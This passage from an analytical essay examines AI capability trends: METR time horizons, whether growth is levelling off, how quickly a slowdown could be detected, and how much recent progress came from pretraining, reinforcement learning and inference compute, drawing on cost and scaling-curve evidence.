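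People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the success curves of people and models both slope downwards. The new horizon is the task length at which they cross. If the model's curve has slope b and the human curve has slope c, a small gain in ability moves the 50% horizon in proportion to 1/b but moves the crossing point in proportion to 1/(b − c). When the slopes are similar, b − c is small, so the crossing point moves very fast. It disappears once models are more reliable than people at every length. This is a reasonable way to measure when models overtake people, but the doubling time would shorten as the slopes converged, even if ability rose at a constant rate.

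### Has growth already started to level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They used TH1 results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

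A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. At this curve's midpoint, June 2025, the best horizon was around 100 minutes, between o3's 94 and Grok 4's 109, so the curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December, was well above that, though the low end of its confidence interval was not. Two weeks after the paper's release, the result for Opus 4.6 ruled out that ceiling, because even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above it.

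The curve had looked good because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, so the largest horizons counted most. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 20% adds about 1,200 times as much squared error as missing a five-minute one by 20%. The fit therefore depended mostly on the last few models, and the data ended in the slow stretch of 2025, just before Opus 4.5. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 20% miss the same weight at any length.

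Their second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason why growth might slow. It splits ability into a base part, which comes mostly from pretraining, and a reasoning part, which multiplies it:

h = g₁ × B × (1 + g₂ × R)

B and R are both sigmoids in the model's release date, R is zero for models that don't reason, and g₁ and g₂ are constants. In the fit, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model, and reasoning ability would pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as growth in base ability was slowing, which made two S-curves look like one exponential.

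The forecast also implies a ceiling. If the base part had almost levelled off by June 2026, the horizon could never exceed about twice its value that month. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to about 5.5 hours by then, which puts the ceiling at roughly 11 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate was already higher in February, although its interval included values below the ceiling, and the working-week horizon on TH2 is more than three times the ceiling. The suites differ, but not by enough to make the forecast fit these results. The horizon could still level off later and at a higher value.

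Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids flattens once the last one has passed its midpoint. In that simplified case the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each sigmoid's percentage growth rate declines from the start, and when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Growth in METR's horizons has sped up, so any explanation of this kind needs a new source of progress to have entered partway through, as reasoning does in Ge and colleagues' fitted model. Their forecast failed, but their more general point still holds. If progress comes from a series of advances that each run out, exponential growth lasts only as long as new advances keep arriving. They presented the analysis as a plausible alternative to METR's, and noted that they had judged it on the same data they used to fit it.

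### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Write E for the exponential that a sigmoid follows at first and c for its ceiling. The sigmoid is then

h = E / (1 + E/c)

The sigmoid is about 1% below the exponential when E is 1% of the ceiling, and 9% below when E is 10% of the ceiling. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to detect gaps of this size. Ceilings of ten times and a thousand times the current horizon would therefore produce practically the same data.

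When the exponential E equals the ceiling c, the sigmoid is at its midpoint and one full doubling behind the exponential. Its percentage growth rate has halved by then, so its doubling time is twice as long as at the start. But the horizon also gains the most hours per month at the midpoint, so a sigmoid can be detected from the doubling time well before it is visible on a chart with a linear scale. If growth had been following a sigmoid and the doubling time had lengthened by less than 25% so far, the ceiling would be at least five times the current horizon.

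Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth paths fit the TH1.1 results about equally well: a plain exponential, an accelerating curve, a flexible power law and a curve that levels off. The exponential has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval: 3.7 to 5.1) and reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average. The accelerating curve gets there in November 2027, and the levelling-off curve almost never does. The power law could have bent in either direction, and the data favoured a slight upward bend.

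### How soon would a slowdown show?

If the doubling time lengthens from T₁ to T₂, then after m months the frontier horizon has fallen behind the old trend by

m × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) doublings

If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to seven, task length would be 0.4 doublings below the old trend after three months and 0.8 after six. Whether that gap would be noticeable depends on how far individual models normally stray from the trend. Five leading models on TH1.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) typically fall 0.3 doublings above or below a line with a 3.6-month doubling time, a difference of about a quarter in task length.

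The next table uses that scatter and assumes one new frontier model every three months. Growth is steady for a year, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, then suddenly slows. A slowdown counts as detected when the estimated bend in the line reaches twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| New doubling time | Time to detect | Horizon by then, as a share of the old trend |
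|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 21 months | 32% |
| 7 months | 9 months | 43% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 44% |

Confirming a return to a seven-month doubling time would take three new models. Confirming a milder slowdown, to five months, would take nearly two years, by which time the frontier horizon would be less than a third of what the faster trend predicted. If models' horizons deviated twice as much from the trend, as they might near the ceiling of a task suite, detecting even the change to seven months would take more than two years.

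These figures are optimistic because they assume that we know when the slowdown began. If we look for the most convincing date after the fact, we will find bends in random scatter, so we need stronger evidence for a bend. The figures also assume that the tasks stay the same. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 raised the measured growth rate for models since 2024 by 22%. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to five, the growth rate would fall by 28%, so a change of suite could hide most of the slowdown. METR (2026) pointed out that its confidence intervals describe how much results could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the 22% increase occurred even though TH1.1 kept most of the old ones.

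The frontier can also change pace when the lead passes from one company to another. On the ECI, nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and then took the lead. A frontier trend includes only the best model at any time, so one company's progress could slow for months without affecting it. Fitting a separate trend for each company would reveal such a slowdown, but each fit would rely on even fewer models.

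A slowdown could have begun without yet showing in METR's data. TH1.1 became unreliable for the best models in spring 2026, and TH2 did not arrive until November. If TH2 measures every new frontier model as precisely as TH1.1 measured those of 2025, a return to a seven-month doubling time at the start of July would become statistically clear around April 2027.

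## How much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning?

Most of the growth in OpenAI models' time horizons between 2023 and late 2025 came from RL and from the extra inference compute that RL-trained models can use. Hardly any came from better pretraining. RL and inference compute grew together, so their separate shares are uncertain. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, and recent growth probably depends less on RL than growth in 2025 did.

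### Equal loss, unequal ability

The best evidence comes from pretraining losses, which AI companies used to keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He proposed loss as a shared measure for deciding when companies should slow down.

The loss in question is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

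L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower log-perplexity (L) means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had an L of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 gave it about 40%.

The loss of OpenAI's main models barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, except in the larger GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (all training after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. The TH1.1 horizon still doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

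GPT-4o and o3 offer the cleanest comparison. Their losses were roughly equal, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. These appear to be ECI scores, since Epoch AI lists o3 at 147. The gap is just as clear on METR's tasks, where GPT-4o has a horizon of about five minutes and o3 has one of 121 minutes.

Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. A base model is what pretraining produces, before any RL. If the analysts are right, the losses match because the models share a base model, and 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL.

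Anthropic answered with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on RL at all. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan writes that large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss. He therefore thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica, he also warns that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of RL.

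About two-thirds of OpenAI's gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5 came with o1, its first full reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored about 143 seven months later, and GPT-5 reached 150 eight months after that. Progress from o1 to GPT-5, on an unchanged base model, slowed to about 11 points a year, but this was still nearly twice the six points a year at the frontier of non-reasoning models.

These comparisons rule out pretraining as the main cause at OpenAI, but they don't show that RL produced all of the remaining gain. Post-training also includes training on worked examples, and later models had better tools. The timing doesn't match exactly either, since Epoch AI dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

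The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI measured them on a small amount of its own code that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Tokens that cover more text are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change could not explain the difference between GPT-4o and o3 if they share a base model.

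### Pretraining improves again

The flat stretch ended in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The second slope is about seven times as steep, though other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

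gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. On this view, the steep fall is mostly catching up, and it should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

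Anthropic's curve fits that explanation reasonably well. The company's loss kept falling before 2026, according to Techkoll, and the acceleration since then is less clear than OpenAI's. Pretraining therefore contributed to Anthropic's progress throughout, and the finding that it contributed almost nothing before 2026 applies only to OpenAI. The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

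Pretraining may also explain part of Anthropic's big jump in spring 2026. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research but gave no details. The analysis also reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining.

OpenAI's pretraining progress sped up, which should have led to better finished models, yet METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a short research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much of their performance comes from lower loss and how much from better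 use of tokens.

If pretraining added more in 2026 than in 2025 and overall growth stayed the same, then RL and longer reasoning must have added less. The sceptics would then be right about RL, and renewed gains from pretraining would have hidden the slowdown in the totals. But loss on OpenAI's own code may exaggerate how much the base models improved at other things, in which case there is no shortfall from RL and longer reasoning to explain. The METR researchers offer their account only as a possibility.

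### An estimate from open-weight models

Outsiders can measure the loss of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much of their progress came from somewhere other than better base models. The fitted equation is

ECI = α + βL + γD

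Here L is the base model's log-perplexity, D is the finished model's release date, and γ is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. The estimated γ was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed L was 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

If the horizon doubles with roughly every seven ECI points, then at 13.3 points a year it doubles about every six months, and at 6.9 points a year it doubles about once a year. On this estimate, if the industry stopped improving its base models, progress would continue at about half speed.

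Ivanov measured perplexity separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the main result barely changed. This is relevant to one criticism of OpenAI's data, that recent models do well on code because companies now train on more of it.

RL's own share could be well below 52%, because γ captures everything that improves with time at a given loss. That includes longer reasoning and any training on the outputs of stronger models, which makers of open-weight models can use to catch up cheaply. But the sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the initial jump from non-reasoning models, which was the largest single gain at OpenAI. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

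### Taking away written reasoning

Another approach is to keep the trained model but stop it from writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, published in June 2026, measured time horizons this way and found that they doubled roughly every year.

METR's latest estimate is that task length doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, for models that can reason freely. Without written reasoning it doubles once a year, which is also slower than the seven-month trend METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If the tasks were comparable, about 70% of the growth would have depended on written reasoning.

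Requiring a model to answer at once partly controls for RL, because much of RL's effect appears in written reasoning. RL teaches a reasoning model to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach, all of which take tokens. A model that must answer at once can't do these things or use extra inference compute, so its performance is closer to the ability it gained from pretraining.

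The restricted horizon can still include some gains from RL, because RL changes the same weights that produce an immediate answer. A model trained on a kind of problem thousands of times may produce the solution without any working. If the restricted horizon does include such gains, 70% is too low an estimate of RL's contribution.

There is a larger error in the other direction. Better pretraining can make every step of a long chain of reasoning more reliable, and a test with no chain will mostly miss this. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q and one failed step ruins the task. The number of steps at which success falls to 50% is

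n = ln 0.5 / ln q

Raising q from 98% to 99% increases n from 34 steps to 69. This gain of one percentage point on single steps might barely show up on a test of immediate answers, but it doubles the length of task that the model can complete. So some of the 70% that depends on written reasoning may have started in pretraining. The restriction also removes both RL-trained reasoning and extra inference compute, so we can't tell from it how much each one adds.

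### Better training or longer reasoning?

Toby Ord argued in 2025 that most of the gain from reasoning models came from the longer reasoning itself. This matters because a company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning on each task. If an extra $100 million of RL improves a model that completes a billion tasks, the training adds ten cents to the cost of each task. If the model instead needs ten times as much inference compute, a task that used to cost $1 costs $10.

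When OpenAI launched o3, it reported that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten. Any comparison between o1 and o3 therefore combines the effects of both changes, which makes them hard to separate.

Charts of scores against inference compute don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Their horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force, meaning many attempts at the same problem, can produce a similar line. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and a checker recognises correct answers, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time and 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The essay's guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but it finds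 little evidence for this in the data that OpenAI shared.

Dividing the credit between RL and inference compute is harder still because each makes the other more valuable. A model without RL training tends to wander when it writes for longer, while a trained one uses the extra tokens to check its work. The success rates below are invented to illustrate the problem.

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
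|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 35% |
| After RL | 40% | 70% |

The total gain is 40 points. If RL is added first, it contributes 10 points and longer reasoning then contributes 30, so inference compute accounts for 75% of the gain. If longer reasoning is added first, it contributes 5 points and RL then contributes 35, so inference compute accounts for about 13%. The same four results therefore support a conclusion like Ord's under the first order and the opposite conclusion under the second. Both orders are valid, but the first suits Ord's concern because it shows how much of the gain a customer loses by not paying for long reasoning.

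In reply to the inference argument, Greenblatt distinguishes between models using more compute because they are attempting larger tasks and models using more compute on tasks of the same size. Only in the second case does the gain come from extra inference compute. For example, if a person costs $100 an hour, a model that completes a one-hour task for $2 costs 2% as much as the person. If a later model completes a ten-hour task for $20, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 2% of what the person would charge. If the later model needs $20 for the original one-hour task, its cost has risen to 20% of the person's, and the company can't repeat that increase many times.

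### What completed tasks cost

Greenblatt's distinction suggests looking at cost as a share of the human cost. Call this share s, the human wage w and the price of a unit of compute π. A task at the horizon h then gets an amount of compute equal to

C = s × w × h / π

Now suppose that the model itself doesn't improve, and that its horizon grows with the square root of the compute it uses, so that four times the compute doubles the horizon. The square root is only an illustration, and the true relationship varies between models and tasks. Substituting h = k√C, where k is a constant, gives

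h = k² × s × w / π

With wages and compute prices fixed, an unchanged model can reach a horizon 12 times longer only if s also rises 12-fold.

In March 2025, inference spending had a lot of room to rise. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. Over the following year, the frontier horizon went from about one hour to 12. If inference compute alone had produced that gain, then under the square-root rule the cost of a run would have risen from, for example, 5% of the human price to 60%. Reaching a working-week horizon, like the one reported for GPT-6 Astra, would have raised it to about twice the human price.

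Some costs have moved in that direction. Ord has since written that the hourly costs of some models are close to those of people. But the price of any given task can fall rapidly even when the hardest tasks are expensive, and such a fall is what distinguishes better models from more spending.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, estimated that a preview version of o3 scored 88% in December 2024 at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, a roughly 390-fold reduction in cost. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in that year, so better base models don't explain much of the saving.

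RL probably helped lower the cost by teaching models to reach an answer with less wasted reasoning, but other factors contributed. Tokens became cheaper, and the o3 preview was unusually wasteful because it made many attempts at each puzzle. Companies may also have trained on similar puzzles. Even if these other factors account for a 40-fold reduction in cost, the model would still need only about a tenth as much compute for the same score.

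The cost evidence therefore supports Ord on the first reasoning models and Greenblatt on later ones. The jump to o1 and o3 relied on a large increase in compute per task and would have been much smaller without it. From 2025 onwards, models also got better at using a given amount of compute, and more spending alone probably doesn't explain the rise in horizons from one hour to a working week. There is still no series of METR horizons measured at a fixed share of human cost. If horizons in that series doubled as fast as the published ones, inference spending could not be driving the trend.

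### What each source implies for the pace

Growth that came only from inference compute would slow sharply. Going from 5% of the human cost to 100% multiplies s by 20, which gives 4.3 doublings of the horizon under the square-root rule. At one doubling every 3.6 months, those would take about 16 months. After that, raising s further would make the model more expensive than a person, so the horizon could double only as often as the price of compute halved. If the price halved every two years, the horizon would double every two years.

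Growth from pretraining has a different limit. If gw is right that OpenAI is catching up, pretraining's contribution should shrink once the company clears its backlog, perhaps within a few model generations. Pachocki expects more from pretraining, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in it could come as soon as 2027. People who doubt that RL generalises would also worry least about gains from pretraining, because it covers nearly every subject.

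If RL is the main cause, each company's rate of progress may have risen only once. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning explains both OpenAI's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. Many people instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, but agents in 2024 were too weak to have done the same for OpenAI. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so the RL explanation works only if Anthropic began large-scale RL well after it began RL for reasoning.

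A one-time increase in the rate of progress would not make growth keep accelerating, but the faster rate need not be brief. It would last as long as each company could afford to keep increasing RL training and kept getting similar gains from it.

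## Do the gains shrink as reinforcement learning gets more expensive?

On most published curves, each equal gain from RL requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so each gain takes far more compute than the one before. The time horizon's doubling time still stays constant if every tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor and RL compute grows tenfold every year. It lengthens only if growth in RL compute slows or each tenfold increase starts to multiply the horizon by less.

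RL compute will almost certainly grow more slowly at some point, because it can't grow faster than total training compute for long. The evidence is mixed on whether each tenfold increase in RL compute yields a smaller gain than the last. Forecasters who expected a slowdown by 2026 have so far underestimated time horizons.

### RL compute catches up with the total

In 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated how long companies could keep increasing RL compute faster than total training compute. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon make up a large part of the total, and could then grow only about as fast as the total.

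Epoch AI used R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scores close to o1, as a rough starting point. It estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on R1's RL, or 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. RL compute would have to grow about 170-fold to reach 10²⁶, which would take seven to 11 months if it grew tenfold every three to five months.

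Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while RL's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in 18 months. Over those 18 months, total compute grows eightfold and RL's share grows 50-fold, so RL compute grows 400-fold, or about 54-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, RL compute growth slows to fourfold a year.

Suppose also that the horizon h depends only on RL compute C, through a power law:

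h = a × C^k

Here a and k are constants. If C grows by a factor of g each year, the doubling time in months is

T = 12 × ln 2 / (k × ln g)

When g falls from 54 to 4, T rises by a factor of ln 54 / ln 4, or about 2.9, whatever the value of k. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 10.4 months. The table shows the example over two and a half years, starting from a one-hour horizon.

| Month | Total compute (start = 1) | RL's share | RL compute (start = 1) | Horizon |
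|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 | 3.7% | 7.4 | 3.2 hours |
| 12 | 4 | 14% | 54 | 10 hours |
| 18 | 8 | 50% | 400 | 32 hours |
| 24 | 16 | 50% | 800 | 48 hours |
| 30 | 32 | 50% | 1,600 | 71 hours |

The horizon grows by about 22 hours in the last six months of fast growth and by about 24 hours in the final six months of the table, even though its doubling time has almost tripled by then. A company couldn't avoid the slowdown by raising RL's share of compute again. Going from 50% to 90% would give only a one-time 1.8-fold increase in RL compute, and would take away most of the compute left for pretraining.

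The weakest assumption is that the horizon depends on RL compute alone. Ivanov estimated that about half of recent progress in open-weight models came from better base models. If RL accounted for half of the doublings and the other half continued at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 5.3 instead of 10.4. METR would need more than a year of new models to confirm a change of that size.

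### How large RL's share has become

Leading companies rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to RL, and estimates differ even for DeepSeek, which has disclosed more than most. Epoch AI put the RL for R1 at about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, an earlier version that DeepSeek trained for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour).

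Some good reasoning models used much less RL compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 0.01%. But their makers had first trained them on reasoning written by other models, so they offer little evidence of how much RL compute is needed to advance the frontier.

xAI's Grok 4 has the highest published share of training compute spent on RL. A chart in its July 2025 launch video suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining, according to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025). Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

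At that level RL stops being cheap to scale. If RL makes up a share s of total training compute, using ten times as much RL multiplies the total by

1 + 9s

If RL accounts for 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by 9%, but if it accounts for 50%, the total rises 5.5-fold. Ord estimated that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make training roughly a million times as expensive. He expected room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

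### One bit per attempt

Longer tasks could also make RL less productive, because each attempt costs more and may still end in a single pass or fail. The information in such a result depends on how predictable it is. If a model passes with probability p, an attempt yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 50%, which is the maximum. It falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. Training on tasks far beyond a model's ability is therefore wasteful, since nearly every attempt fails and the failures are no surprise.

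Pretraining provides much more information per token than RL. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each token still provides about three bits late in pretraining. Reasoning models of o1's generation produced more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so RL provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks near o3's horizon, which take people about an hour and a half, he guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens, which would reduce the information to less than a millionth of a bit per token.

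Getting little information from each unit of compute doesn't by itself make RL's returns diminish. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, the curve of ability against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The slope falls only if RL yields less information per unit of compute as training continues, which could happen if attempts get longer.

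Suppose the tokens in an attempt rise in proportion to the time the task takes people. If a 90-minute task needs a million tokens, a 40-hour task needs about 27 million. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, attempts at tasks of that length use ten times as many tokens, so RL compute must grow tenfold to run the same number of attempts. If compute grows only fourfold, the number of attempts falls by 60%. Keeping that number from falling would limit the horizon to fourfold growth a year, a doubling time of six months.

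Attempts may not lengthen that much, though. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL training with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including the AIME maths competition, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens. It then began to write more again, and its scores rose further.

Partial credit can also increase the information from each attempt. Suppose a grader checks ten separate parts of a project, and the model has an independent, even chance of passing each one. One attempt then yields ten bits instead of one. If the number of checks grows with the length of the project, the information per token needn't fall. This works best for projects that divide into parts a computer can check.

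There are limits to how much detailed grading helps. In his Oxford Martin essay, Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but he doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from it. Detailed grading can also take a lot of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes pass-or-fail rewards as a weak signal that takes little compute, and notes that models trained to grade intermediate steps need inference compute of their own.

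Companies can also train on shorter tasks. Ord points out that a model already passes most of these, so each result carries less information. But short attempts also take less compute. The model in the earlier example, with a 16-hour horizon and b = 0.6, passes about 92% of one-hour tasks, so each attempt yields about 0.41 bits. If an attempt at a one-hour task takes a sixteenth as much compute as an attempt at a 16-hour task, RL on one-hour tasks yields 6.6 times as much information for the same compute.

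Training on short tasks can still help with long ones, because a model that completes each step more reliably can finish longer tasks. But short tasks can't teach some skills, such as recovering from a mistake made days earlier. Khatri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they raised the limit on a model's output during training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The higher limit made training less efficient at first but eventually led to higher scores.

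Bits also differ in value. A model can learn a lot of internet text without becoming more useful, while the result of an RL attempt is nearly always relevant to the task. RL may need few bits if the model can already do most of what the task requires. For example, picking one of eight equally likely strategies takes three bits.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that RL does work partly in this way. They compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL on 240 maths questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of different strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the earlier model's 16 answers to the same question, and some of those strategies may have been too rare before RL to appear in 16 attempts.

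This would explain how RL can achieve so much with so little information. It would also give a reason for its gains to run out, since a model that already picks the best strategy it knows can't improve by choosing better.

### What ten times more RL buys

Ord estimated the returns to RL from OpenAI's charts. In the chart published at o1's launch, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, 10,000 times as much raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute, but only 100 times as much inference compute. He roughly estimated that RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match the improvement from one early GPT generation to the next.

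Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questioned the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's o1 charts contained few data points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axis. Epoch AI also thought RL methods had probably improved a lot since o3, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of the cost.

It cited a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which their own method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. When a score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, doubling the slope reduces the compute multiple needed for a given improvement to its square root, so an improvement that took 10,000 times as much RL compute would take 100 times as much. In the catch-up example, doubling k would cut the later doubling time from 10.4 months to 5.2, offsetting most of the slowdown.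 However, the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI probably used for o1 and o3, so the gain may not hold at that scale.

### Curves that level off

The experiments behind ScaleRL took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues trained mostly on maths problems with an eight-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They described its average pass rate R after an amount of RL compute C with a saturating curve:

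R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The measured value of B for ScaleRL is about 2. At that value, a model makes 20% of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Most of the improvement comes over a less than tenfold increase in compute, and further training adds little.

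In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the pass rate well up to 100,000. The ceiling for ScaleRL in their comparison of methods was 61%.

But the ceiling depended on how they trained the model. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems and longer outputs also raised it. Many other changes made training faster but barely moved the ceiling. Some methods that looked better early in training fell behind later, so researchers can pick the wrong method from short experiments unless they fit the whole curve.

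A time horizon can keep growing quickly while a pass rate flattens, because the pass rate can't exceed 100% and the horizon has no upper limit. In METR's formula with b = 0.6, raising the pass rate on tasks of one length from 50% to 90% takes 3.7 doublings of the horizon, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes another four doublings. The 100% limit can't explain a curve that levels off at 61%, because many of the problems remain unsolved.

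Such a ceiling applies to one model training on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same collection of about 52,000 problems, dropping those it had mastered. AI companies can add new problems and start again from a better base model. The curve therefore shows that more compute alone eventually stops helping, but not where progress across successive models would stop.

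Cheng and colleagues tested whether a plateau can be predicted from early results. They trained one copy of their model on maths and another on maths and code, then fitted the saturating curve and a straight line to each run's results against the logarithm of compute. After 200 training steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with maths and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

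A company that sees steady gains over a tenfold increase in RL therefore can't count on the next tenfold increase giving as much. But one run leveling off doesn't mean that others will.

### Stronger base models and longer curves

A better base model can raise both the ceiling on performance and the rate of improvement. Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which outperformed the eight-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute.

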